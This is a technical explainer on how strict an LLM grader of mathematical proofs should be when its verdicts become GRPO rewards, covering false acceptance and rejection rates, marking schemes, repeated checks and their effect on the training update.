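# Setting grader strictness for proof rewards in reinforcement learning

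## How a graded proof becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model tries a problem several times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. In mathematics, the reward that is easiest to compute comes from an answer key. A short program compares the final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A proof has to be assessed on its argument, so training usually involves two models. The prover, which is the model being trained, writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The grader, a second language model, reads each proof and returns a verdict or a score, which becomes the reward. Graders mistakenly accept some flawed proofs and reject some valid ones. A developer can make a grader stricter so that it catches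 more flawed proofs, but it will then also reject more valid ones. The choice of strictness affects what the prover learns.

### Why a proof has no answer key

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with two competition problems. The first fixes positive integers k and d and asks for a proof that, for all sufficiently large odd n, every digit of n^k in base 2n exceeds d. The question already states the conclusion, so there is no separate answer to check. The second asks for all pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of a^n + b and b^n + a takes the same value for every sufficiently large n. Its answer, a = b = 1, is easy to guess from small cases, and the hard part is proving that no other pair works.

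A reward based only on the final answer would also reward guesses. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) observes that a model can reach a correct answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, and that models trained on such rewards still often write invalid proofs. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues selected solutions that reached the right answer on answer-based contest problems and had human judges, mostly former olympiad contestants, check the reasoning. When a valid proof was required, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. The two models had found similar numbers of correct answers, so grading only the answers would not have shown this difference.

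The drop can be far larger. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), Grok 3 mini scored 71.5% on final answers but 6.0% when its steps also had to be sound, and o1 fell from 62.5% to 8.0%. The problems and checking procedures differ too much between the two studies to compare the sizes of the drops. Later models can also prove much more than these did, but a final-answer reward is still flawed because it gives the same score to a sound argument and a lucky one, whatever the model's ability.

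One option is to write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, where a program checks every step. However, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out that the program certifies only the formal statement, which may not match the problem that someone meant to pose. Proofs in prose have to be read, and training requires grading more of them than people can read. Thirteen judges took four weeks to build the corpus of about 5,000 graded proofs that Dekoninck and colleagues published. The training run described next would use that many in five steps.

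### One training step

*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a small prover with 4 billion parameters and published the recipe. Each training step draws 64 olympiad-style problems from a pool that excludes problems the starting model never solved and those it solved in at least 70% of its attempts. The prover writes 16 attempts at each problem, or 1,024 per step, each up to 50,000 tokens (word fragments) long. The grader, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, reads each attempt alongside a marking scheme for that problem and returns a whole number from 0 to 7.

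These scores do not act on the prover directly. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, first compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. Older methods trained an additional network to predict how much reward to expect, and GRPO replaces that prediction with the group's own average. The result is the group-relative advantage:

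advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the grader gives each attempt a reward of 1 (accept) or 0 (reject), and accepts two out of 16. The mean reward is 2/16 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. Each accepted attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each of the 14 rejected attempts has an advantage of (0 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ −0.38. Gupta and Joshi note that some variants of the method don't divide by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages +0.875 and −0.125.

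Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives rare acceptances more weight. A single accepted proof among 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, while each accepted proof in a group with eight acceptances gets only +1. If the grader accepts all 16 attempts, or none, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prover learns nothing from that problem. Qu and colleagues chose 16 attempts after trying 4 and 8 because, at 16, only 2–3% of problems had no successful attempt.

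The optimiser then changes the prover's parameters so that tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable in their context, and tokens in attempts with a negative advantage become less probable. Moving a token's probability past a cap brings no further benefit, which keeps one batch from changing the prover too much. *DeepSeekMath* also penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy, but Qu and colleagues left this penalty out. The updated prover writes the next batch of attempts, and the loop repeats.

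When the grader scores only the finished proof, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Training therefore makes a good lemma less likely if it appears in a rejected proof, and an unjustified step more likely if it appears in an accepted one. The formula also has no term for whether the proof is valid, so if one of the two accepted proofs in the example has a hole that the grader missed, it still receives +2.65.

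Uniform severity, however, cancels out. If a grader takes one point off every attempt in a group, the mean also falls by one point and the advantages don't change. Qu and colleagues relied on this when they chose their grader. They subtracted the group mean from each candidate grader's scores before comparing them, so that no candidate would be penalized for being uniformly stricter or more generous. Severity matters when it changes the spacing of the scores within a group, and whether it does depends heavily on the grading scale.

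### Three scales and one missing line

Three kinds of scale are common. Dekoninck et al. used a binary scale of accept or reject. Shao et al. used three levels: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap. Ma et al. and Qu et al. adopted the 0-to-7 scale of the major olympiads, with a marking scheme for each problem that awards points for intermediate results and deducts them for particular faults.

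A problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, whose marking scheme Ma and colleagues print, shows how much the scale matters. Let P be a real polynomial of degree n with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term, and let k be smaller than n. Every polynomial a_k x^k + … + a_0 that divides P has at least one zero among its k + 1 coefficients, and the task is to prove that P has a nonreal root. The standard proof begins by assuming that n = k + 1, which takes a line or two to justify. If all the roots of P were real, a polynomial with any k + 1 of them as its roots would divide P and so satisfy the same hypothesis. A proof might make this assumption without justifying it and do everything else properly.

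The marking scheme caps such a proof at 6 out of 7. The three-level scale gives it 0.5 because it omits a detail. Dekoninck and colleagues instructed their judges to accept any proof that would earn at least 5 points, so it would probably pass. A developer who accepts only perfect scores would reject it. The table applies the GRPO formula to a group of 16 that contains this proof, one complete proof, and 14 attempts that score zero.

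| Scale | Score of the proof with the missing line | Its advantage | Advantage of the complete proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept at 5 of 7 or more | 1 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| 0 to 7 | 6 | +2.41 | +2.87 |
| 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0.5 | +1.54 | +3.44 |
| Accept only 7 of 7 | 0 | −0.26 | +3.87 |

Accepting proofs at 5 points gives the prover no incentive to supply the missing line. The 0-to-7 scale gives it a small incentive and the three-level scale a larger one, but both still reward the incomplete proof well above the failures. Accepting only proofs that score 7 creates the largest difference in reward between the complete and incomplete proofs, but gives a nearly complete argument the same reward as a worthless one.

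### "Valid" is a convention

Someone has to decide whether this proof is valid before anyone can say that a grader erred on it. Mathematicians routinely omit steps, and how much they may omit depends on their readers. People who build graders set the limit with written rules, which differ. Dekoninck and colleagues allow a small calculation slip that is easy to repair, a missed edge case that is easy to settle, and a skipped step that follows without much reasoning. They don't allow a step labelled trivial that is not immediately obvious, or an omitted stretch of heavy algebra, even if the proof outlines the method. Under their rules, a proof may cite any theorem that has a Wikipedia article. Shao and colleagues gave their grader stricter instructions on citations. A proof that relies on a result from a paper must also prove that result, or it cannot score 1. The same citation can therefore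 be acceptable under one set of rules and reduce the reward by half under the other.

Marking schemes specify which omissions lose points on each problem. One scheme from Qu and colleagues is for a problem about a sequence in which each term is the number of divisors of the previous term plus a constant. The task is to prove that the sequence eventually repeats. A solution loses no points for stating without proof that a number m has at most m/2 + 1 divisors. But if it proves that the sequence stays bounded and never mentions that a bounded sequence of whole numbers must revisit some value, it can score at most 5. Many mathematicians would consider the second omission no worse than the first.

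Experts who share a rulebook still disagree. In the study by Dekoninck and colleagues, pairs of judges agreed on whether to accept or reject 90.4% of proofs, which implies that each judge errs about 5% of the time if their mistakes are independent. Finer scales leave more room for disagreement. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts marked 48 olympiad solutions with planted errors. They gave the same mark out of 7 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. Ma and colleagues report 87.5% agreement within one point. Most of the conflicts that Dekoninck and colleagues examined arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so differences in grading convention do not explain all of the disagreement. A one-point difference is enough to move a proof across an acceptance threshold, and a grader's measured error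 rate depends on whose marks are treated as correct.

### Error rates

Once a convention is in place, every proof is either valid or flawed, and the grader either accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows the average number of each outcome for two invented graders, given 1,000 attempts of which 100 are valid. Grader L is lenient and accepts 90% of valid proofs and 5% of flawed ones. Grader S is strict and accepts 60% of valid proofs and 0.5% of flawed ones.

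| Proof | Verdict | Outcome | Grader L | Grader S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Accept | Correct acceptance | 90 | 60 |
| Valid | Reject | False rejection | 10 | 40 |
| Flawed | Accept | False acceptance | 45 | 4.5 |
| Flawed | Reject | Correct rejection | 855 | 895.5 |

The following quantities describe a grader and the proofs it reads:

- The **false acceptance rate** (FPR, for "false positive rate") is the share of flawed proofs that the grader accepts: 5% for L and 0.5% for S.
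- The **false rejection rate** (FNR, for "false negative rate") is the share of valid proofs that the grader rejects: 10% for L and 40% for S.
- The **true acceptance rate** (TPR) is the share of valid proofs that the grader accepts, or 1 − FNR: 90% for L and 60% for S.
- **Youden's index** (J) is TPR − FPR: 0.85 for L and 0.595 for S. A perfect grader has J = 1. At J = 0 the grader accepts flawed proofs as often as valid ones, and its verdict carries no information.
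- The **success rate** (q) is the share of the prover's attempts at a problem that are valid proofs, here 10%.
- **Precision** is the share of accepted proofs that are valid, or q × TPR ÷ (q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR). For L it is 90/135, about 67%, and for S it is 60/64.5, about 93%.

L has the better Youden's index and S the better precision, so neither grader is simply more accurate. Precision also depends on the prover. When only 1% of attempts at a problem are valid, flawed proofs are so numerous that L's precision drops to about 15% and S's to about 55%, even though the graders haven't changed. When half the attempts are valid, both exceed 94%. Precision measured on easy problems is therefore a poor guide to the same grader's rewards on hard ones.

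### One setting, two error rates

L and S could be the same model with different acceptance thresholds. If a grader scores proofs from 0 to 7, raising the threshold from 5 to 6 rejects every proof that scored exactly 5, valid or flawed, and changes no other decision. The false acceptance rate therefore falls or stays the same, while the false rejection rate rises or stays the same. To lower both at once, a developer needs a grader whose scores better separate valid proofs from flawed ones.

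The effect of replacing L with S depends on the prover's success rate. In the table, where 10% of attempts are valid, it removes 40.5 false acceptances per 1,000 attempts but rejects 30 more valid proofs. If half of the attempts were valid, it would remove 22.5 false acceptances and reject 150 more valid proofs. Whether the replacement is worthwhile in either case depends on how much damage each kind of error does once it enters the advantage formula.

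## What makes a grader strict or lenient

A developer can make a grader stricter by raising the score a proof needs to pass, rewording the instructions, or requiring several checks to agree. Giving the grader a reference solution or a marking scheme also changes what it accepts. Some of these changes only trade false acceptances for false rejections, while others reduce both.

### The cut-off and the ROC curve

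The cut-off is the simplest setting to analyse because changing it does not change the scores. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, scored each proof by having a model judge it 16 times and counting the rejections. They tried this with GPT-5-mini on Putnam100, a set of 50 official solutions and 58 flawed model-written solutions to problems from the Putnam, a North American university competition. With a cut-off that accepted every official solution, the grader rejected 28.5% of the flawed ones on average. Allowing it to reject up to 5% of the official solutions raised this to 58.1%, and allowing up to 10% raised it to 75.4%.

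The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a grader's false acceptance rate on the horizontal axis and its true acceptance rate on the vertical axis, with one point for each cut-off. GPT-5-mini's curve on Putnam100 passes close to (72%, 100%), (42%, 95%) and (25%, 90%). Every ROC curve runs from (0%, 0%), where the grader rejects everything, to (100%, 100%), where it accepts everything. A grader that guesses stays on the diagonal between these two points. Youden's index is the height of a point above that diagonal.

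Strictness is a position on the curve, so L and S could lie on the same curve, with L at (5%, 90%) and S at (0.5%, 60%). A better grader has a higher curve, which changing the cut-off cannot produce. The area under the curve measures its overall height. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen valid proof scores better than a randomly chosen flawed one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

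### What the instructions count as a gap

A grader's instructions have to specify which omissions matter and what to do when the grader is unsure. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) tell their grader to call a solution correct only if every step is rigorously justified. They distinguish critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but its support is incomplete. The grader doesn't check steps that depend on a critical error, but when it finds a gap, it assumes the step is true and continues checking. They report, without measurements, that the grader seldom missed critical errors but flagged some steps that mathematicians would not regard as gaps.

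Nie and colleagues set a more lenient standard. A missing justification counts as an error only if the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not supply the argument by standard methods. When a step clearly matters and its justification is missing, the model should lean towards flagging it, because a separate check will review every flag.

Rules like these still leave room for interpretation. In the polynomial problem from the previous section, one proof assumed that n = k + 1 without justification. Huang and Yang's rule counts this omission against the proof. Nie and colleagues' general test would allow it because a reader could supply the missing line, but their list of serious errors includes unjustified "without loss of generality" reductions.

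Ma and colleagues tested the effect of stricter wording on three graders, each given a reference solution and a marking scheme. They told the graders either to apply the scheme flexibly, accepting other valid approaches, or to follow it literally and penalise deviations. The literal instruction lowered average scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points out of 7. This partly corrected the generous scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, but made o3, which had been almost unbiased, too harsh. All three models' rankings of the proofs for each problem also matched the experts' rankings slightly less well. GRPO cancels a uniform drop in scores but not a worse ranking, so stricter wording could make a grader less useful as a reward even if it brings the average score closer to the experts'. The evidence on ranking is limited, however, because each problem had only three proofs.

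### Reference solutions and marking schemes

Graders given only the problem and the proof tend to be too generous. The table gives the average of the grader's score minus the experts' score on ProofBench, a set of 435 model-written competition proofs that Ma and colleagues assembled. A positive number means the grader was too generous.

| Grader | No extra material | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
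|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |

Most of the effect on grading comes from the marking scheme, which does more than lower the scores. Without extra material, o3 over-scored proofs worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. On proofs worth 5 to 7 points, its scores were 0.8 points lower than when it had both documents. The extra material therefore widens the gap between the scores of bad and good proofs, which raises the ROC curve. Agreement on ranking also rose, from 0.10 to 0.43 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.44 to 0.50 for o3, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The scheme has to match the experts' own, though, because o3's accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues replaced it with a newly generated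 one.

Their best grader, ProofGrader, gives o3 both documents and the flexible instruction and takes the median score of five runs. Its scores differ from the experts' by 0.93 points on average and fall within one point 77.7% of the time, compared with 87.5% for pairs of experts. Using ProofGrader to pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems gave an average score of 4.14 points. Perfect choices would have averaged 4.62, and a simple accept-or-reject grader's choices averaged 2.48.

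A grader with an average bias near zero can still accept flawed proofs often, because its generous and harsh mistakes cancel. Ma and colleagues inspected 50 proofs on which ProofGrader's runs had differed from the experts' marks, and found that it gave too much credit about as often as too little. The over-credited proofs often contained a false central claim but followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated techniques. ProofGrader also treated some fatal errors, such as an invalid reduction to a simpler case, as minor omissions.

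Strictness also depends on which model wrote the proof. With both documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro over-scored its own proofs by 1.42 points but slightly under-scored o3's. Some of this difference comes from the proofs themselves, because graders built on o3 and DeepSeek-R1 also scored Gemini's proofs more leniently than o3's. A developer who uses one model family for both prover and grader should still measure this bias.

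### Requiring several checks to agree

A grader can read a proof several times and accept it only if it passes every time. Huang and Yang require five passes in a row. If the readings were independent, a flawed proof would pass all n of them with probability FPRⁿ, and a valid proof with probability TPRⁿ. The table assumes that a single reading accepts 30% of flawed proofs and rejects 5% of valid ones.

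| Checks that must all accept | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 9% | 9.8% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 18.5% | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.007% | 33.7% | 0.66 |

Requiring all eight checks to approve a proof would let through about one flawed proof in 15,000 and reject a third of the valid ones. Requiring at least five of the eight to approve would look even better, with a false acceptance rate of 5.8% and a false rejection rate of 0.04%, both much lower than for a single check.

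This calculation fails for real graders because every check is of the same proof. A grader catches obvious flaws in nearly every check but misses some others nearly every time. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that majority voting left performance on olympiad proofs almost unchanged.

Let p be the probability that one check accepts a particular flawed proof. A single check's false acceptance rate is the average of p over flawed proofs. If n checks must all accept, the rate is the average of pⁿ, which is never smaller than the nth power of the average of p and can be far larger. Suppose that a quarter of flawed proofs contain a gap that the grader never notices, and that it accepts each of the others one time in 15. A single check then accepts 30% of flawed proofs. Eight checks accept 25%, whereas they would accept 0.007% if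 their errors were independent. The same inequality applies to valid proofs, so unanimity also rejects fewer of them than it would if errors were independent.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, measured both effects on university-level proofs. They trained a grader on expert annotations and then required eight passes to agree. The table compares the result on 94 held-out proofs with the result expected if errors were independent.

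| Rule | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 23.0% | 18.6% |
| Eight passes, if independent | 0.0008% | 80.7% |
| Eight passes, measured | 15.0% | 20.6% |

The extra passes removed about a third of the false acceptances and increased false rejections by fewer than two proofs. This is useful, but the grader still accepts many flawed proofs. If a prover succeeded 10% of the time and its proofs were as hard to grade as these, precision would rise only from 28% to 37%.

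Different models can still make the same mistakes. In *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), three Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol labelled every step of 200 proofs, and all four mislabelled the same 26 proofs. If each model had erred independently at its own rate, all four would be expected to mislabel fewer than one proof in common. Some of the 26 may have had wrong reference labels, since a program and a second model produced the labels and an audit disputed many of the steps labelled as errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory that passed twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra before a different checking procedure found an error.

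Experiments outside mathematics have measured how much information is lost when judges make the same errors. If k judges' errors have an average pairwise correlation φ, their votes carry about as much information as k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, a formula that *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) takes from earlier work by Kohli. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a correlation of 0.39 reduced nine judges to 2.18 effective votes, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports about 3.5 effective votes from ten judges of chatbot answers, and changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors. The formula describes the reliability of an average, so it can't predict the false acceptance rate of a unanimity rule, which depends on how many flawed proofs pass nearly every check.

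In *Proof-RM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) labelled proofs for training a grader, keeping a label only if five checks by three models agreed. People then inspected samples from each combination of problem source, proof-writing method and model, and the team discarded a whole combination if the human verdicts matched its labels too rarely.

### Making the checks differ

Repeated checks help more if each one looks for errors in a different place. Huang and colleagues call their approach pessimistic verification because a single reported flaw is enough to reject a proof. The simplest version repeats the same check of the whole proof. A second version divides the proof into short blocks of lines and assigns one check to each, with the full proof in view. The progressive version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. This version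 achieved the best results relative to the computation it used.

With up to seven progressive checks, GPT-5-mini's false acceptance rate on 1,000 olympiad solutions fell from about 34% to 18%, while its false rejection rate rose from 8% to 15%. The checks made the grader stricter and also better at separating valid proofs from flawed ones, raising Youden's index from about 0.58 to 0.67.

The true increase in false rejections may be smaller than the measured one. When Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 supposedly valid proofs that GPT-5 had rejected, they found a critical error in nine, a minor fault in another nine, and baseless objections in only two. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. The samples are small and the reviewers were assessing their own method, but Nie and colleagues found a similar problem in Hard2Verify, a set of model-written competition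 solutions with expert labels. They relabelled as flawed five of the 42 solutions that had been labelled valid. Under the old labels, a grader that correctly rejected those five would have had a false rejection rate of at least 12%.

Requiring unanimity can still be too strict. Nie and colleagues tested a rule that accepts a proof only if it passes all 16 checks, each covering the whole proof. With both GPT-5-mini and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, this rule rejected more than 10% of the valid proofs on Putnam100, all of which are official solutions.

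### Which way graders err

Most models accept flawed proofs more often than they reject valid ones. Kong and colleagues compared the verdicts of 11 graders with those of experts on 888 model-written proofs. The experts separated fatal errors from errors that a small correction would fix. The table shows six of the graders.

| Grader | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Youden's index |
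|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 26.7% | 21.1% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 0.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 0.34 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 separate valid from flawed proofs about equally well by Youden's index, but they differ greatly in strictness. GPT-5.5 has a higher index than both. All three probably make fewer errors on ordinary proofs than these results suggest, because Kong and colleagues favoured proofs on which repeated checks had disagreed. On Hard2Verify, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 86.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of valid and flawed proofs that a grader judges correctly, so this corresponds to a Youden's index of 0.72.

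Of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 66% had reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps, circular arguments and false claims, and 22% had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument. GPT-5.5 rarely made structural errors in its own proofs, but it missed them in other models' work. In 94 of its 95 false rejections, it was too severe, often treating a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as an error.

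Models that write better proofs tend to grade more strictly. Across the 11 models, skill at writing proofs had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the share of flawed proofs caught and −0.49 with the share of valid proofs accepted. Replacing a grader with a more capable model can therefore change how strict the grading is, even if the instructions and cut-off stay the same.

Training data has a similar effect. When Kong and colleagues added hard examples, most of them flawed, their grader's false acceptance rate fell from 27.9% to 20.2%, but its false rejection rate rose from 33.9% to 43.2%. Youden's index barely changed, from 0.38 to 0.37, so the grader had mainly become stricter. They then balanced the set by adding about 1,200 valid proofs, made by repairing flawed ones. This improved the grader. Its false rejection rate fell to 18.6%, its false acceptance rate rose only to 23.0%, and the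 index reached 0.58.

### Comparing graders at the same false rejection rate

Graders that operate at different levels of strictness are hard to compare, so Nie and colleagues set a limit on the false rejection rate and measured how many flawed proofs each grader could catch without exceeding it. They tested OSVerify this way, a procedure that splits grading between a proposer and a validator. The proposer examines the whole proof, then smaller parts of it, and lists possible errors. The validator considers each error separately, with the full proof available, and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It judges each error 16 times, and the proof's score is the largest number of "serious" votes that any one error receives.

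The design is based on the idea that confirming a specific error is easier than finding one. On research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120b achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors. Those are different tasks, so the fairer test is to run the complete procedure on whole proofs. The table gives the share of flawed proofs caught when at most 5% of valid ones are rejected. FirstProof-Eval contains solutions to 20 research-level problems.

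| Model and procedure | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, one judgment | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 16 votes | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, one judgment | 0% | 66.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini, 16 votes | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
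| GPT-5-mini, OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

A zero means that a single judgment rejected more than 5% of valid proofs, so the only way to stay within the limit was to accept every proof. Voting gives each proof a score, which allows a choice of cut-offs, but adding votes soon stops helping. With gpt-oss-120b, going from 16 to 64 votes changed the share of flawed proofs caught from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and left it at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. OSVerify catches more flawed proofs at the same false rejection limit, so its ROC curve is higher there. Still, the best procedure in the table accepts more than a third of the flawed research-level proofs. Nie and colleagues deliberately chose fairly weak models, so current graders may do better.

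The improvement takes enough tokens to matter in training. On Hard2Verify, OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per proof. Grading the 1,024 attempts in one QED-Nano training step at that rate would take over 190 million tokens. When both methods used about 128,000 tokens per proof on Putnam100, OSVerify still caught 86.2% of flawed proofs, compared with 41.4% for voting, so its advantage does not come from using more tokens.

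The percentages in the table are less precise than they look. A 5% limit allows two false rejections among the 50 valid proofs in Putnam100, and only one in each of the other sets, so a single disputed label can move the cut-off. Nie and colleagues also chose each cut-off on the same proofs they used to report the results. In a separate test, they chose it on 100 other official Putnam solutions and required 90% confidence that the false rejection rate would stay below 5%. For the 16 votes of gpt-oss-120b, the only cut-off that met this requirement accepted every proof. OSVerify also met it, and caught 45 of the 58 flawed proofs in Putnam100 while rejecting two of the 50 valid ones. People wrote all of those valid proofs and models wrote all of the flawed ones, whereas a grader used in training has to distinguish valid from flawed proofs by the same prover.

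## How false acceptances and false rejections change the update

Choosing between grader L and grader S requires knowing how false acceptances and false rejections change the update once GRPO has turned the verdicts into advantages. The calculation is simplest for random errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and not on the question or anything else in the answer. The grader then accepts each flawed proof with probability FPR and each valid proof with probability TPR. Real graders also make systematic errors, which depend on features the prover can learn to produce or avoid and can have quite different effects.

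### From error rates to the advantage gap

Suppose that a share q of the prover's attempts at a problem are valid. The grader accepts a share TPR of these and a share FPR of the others, so its overall acceptance rate is

a = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR = FPR + Jq

where J is Youden's index, TPR − FPR. The rewards are all 0 or 1, so their mean is a and their standard deviation is σ = √(a(1 − a)). A large group of attempts will have nearly this mean and standard deviation. Valid proofs earn an average reward of TPR and flawed proofs an average of FPR. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives their expected advantages:

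- valid proofs: (TPR − a) ÷ σ = J(1 − q) ÷ σ
- flawed proofs: (FPR − a) ÷ σ = −Jq ÷ σ

The gap in advantage between correct and flawed answers is J/σ. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive this gap and use it to predict how quickly training moves probability from flawed answers to correct ones. Grading errors reduce J but also change σ, and the change in σ can affect the gap as much as the drop in J.

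The gap can be positive even when most accepted proofs are flawed. On a hard problem with q = 2%, 20 of 1,000 attempts are valid. Grader L accepts 18 of these and 49 of the 980 flawed ones, so its precision is only 27%. Each accepted proof has an advantage of +3.73 and each rejected proof has −0.268. The 49 accepted flawed proofs receive +182.9 in total and the 931 rejected ones receive −249.5, so flawed proofs receive a net −66.6, while valid proofs receive a net +66.6. Because the errors are random, nothing distinguishes the 49 accepted flawed proofs from the other 931, so the penalty on the 931 more than cancels the reinforcement from the 49.

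In GRPO variants that do not divide by the standard deviation, the gap in a large group equals J regardless of the success rate. J is 0.85 for L and 0.595 for S.

### Graders L and S on hard and easy problems

With the division, how L and S compare depends on how often the prover succeeds and how many attempts are in the group.

| Success rate | Grader | Acceptance rate | Precision | Gap in a large group (J/σ) | Gap in groups of 16 |
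|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | L | 6.7% | 27% | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 2% | S | 1.7% | 71% | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 10% | L | 13.5% | 67% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 10% | S | 6.5% | 93% | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 50% | L | 47.5% | 95% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 50% | S | 30.3% | 99% | 1.3 | 1.2 |

In large groups, S has the larger gap when the prover succeeds less than about 8.5% of the time, and L does above that. At a 2% success rate, most of L's acceptances are false, and they raise its σ to 0.250, versus 0.129 for S. S's J is 30% lower than L's, but its σ is 48% lower, so its gap is larger. At a 50% success rate, the two σ values are similar, so L's higher J gives it the larger gap.

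The large-group formula overstates the advantage of accepted proofs for S on hard problems. At q = 2%, it gives an accepted proof an average advantage of about 7.6, but in a group of 16 the advantage cannot exceed 3.87, its value when only one proof is accepted.

An exact calculation uses s, the standard deviation of the rewards in an actual group. In a group of G attempts, the advantages of the accepted ones always add up to G × s, and the grader accepts a × G attempts on average. An accepted attempt therefore has an average advantage of E[s]/a, where E[s] is the average of s over all the groups that could occur. A rejected attempt has an average of −E[s]/(1 − a). Valid and flawed proofs differ by J in their chance of acceptance, so the expected gap is

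J × E[s] ÷ σ²

For S at q = 2%, E[s] is 0.061, less than half of σ, partly because 76% of its groups contain no accepted proof and have s = 0. For L, E[s] is 0.194, or 78% of σ. The gap is therefore 2.6 for L and 2.2 for S, the reverse of the large-group ranking. In groups of 32, the gap is still larger for L (3.1 versus 2.9), but in groups of 64 it is larger for S (3.6 versus 3.3). A stricter grader can therefore produce the stronger update on hard problems, but only if the developer samples enough attempts.

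Precision also affects how much single updates vary. At q = 2%, 42% of L's groups of 16 contain accepted proofs, all of them flawed, so the update reinforces only flawed proofs. For S, the figure is 6%. These misleading updates cancel out over many groups if the errors are random, but a short run on few problems may not include enough groups for this to happen.

### When flawed answers die out

The gap describes one update. To follow a whole run, Rad and colleagues treat the possible answers to a problem as a small set of options, each with its own probability, and ask how GRPO changes those probabilities. In the simplest case, with one flawed option and one correct one, the flawed share p = 1 − q changes at the rate

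dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is a learning rate. The factor p²(1 − p)² makes progress slow when nearly all attempts are flawed or nearly all are valid. Everything else on the right-hand side is positive apart from J and the minus sign, so J alone determines the direction:

- If J is above zero, the flawed share shrinks towards zero.
- If J is zero, the share has no tendency to move either way.
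- If J is below zero, flawed answers take over.

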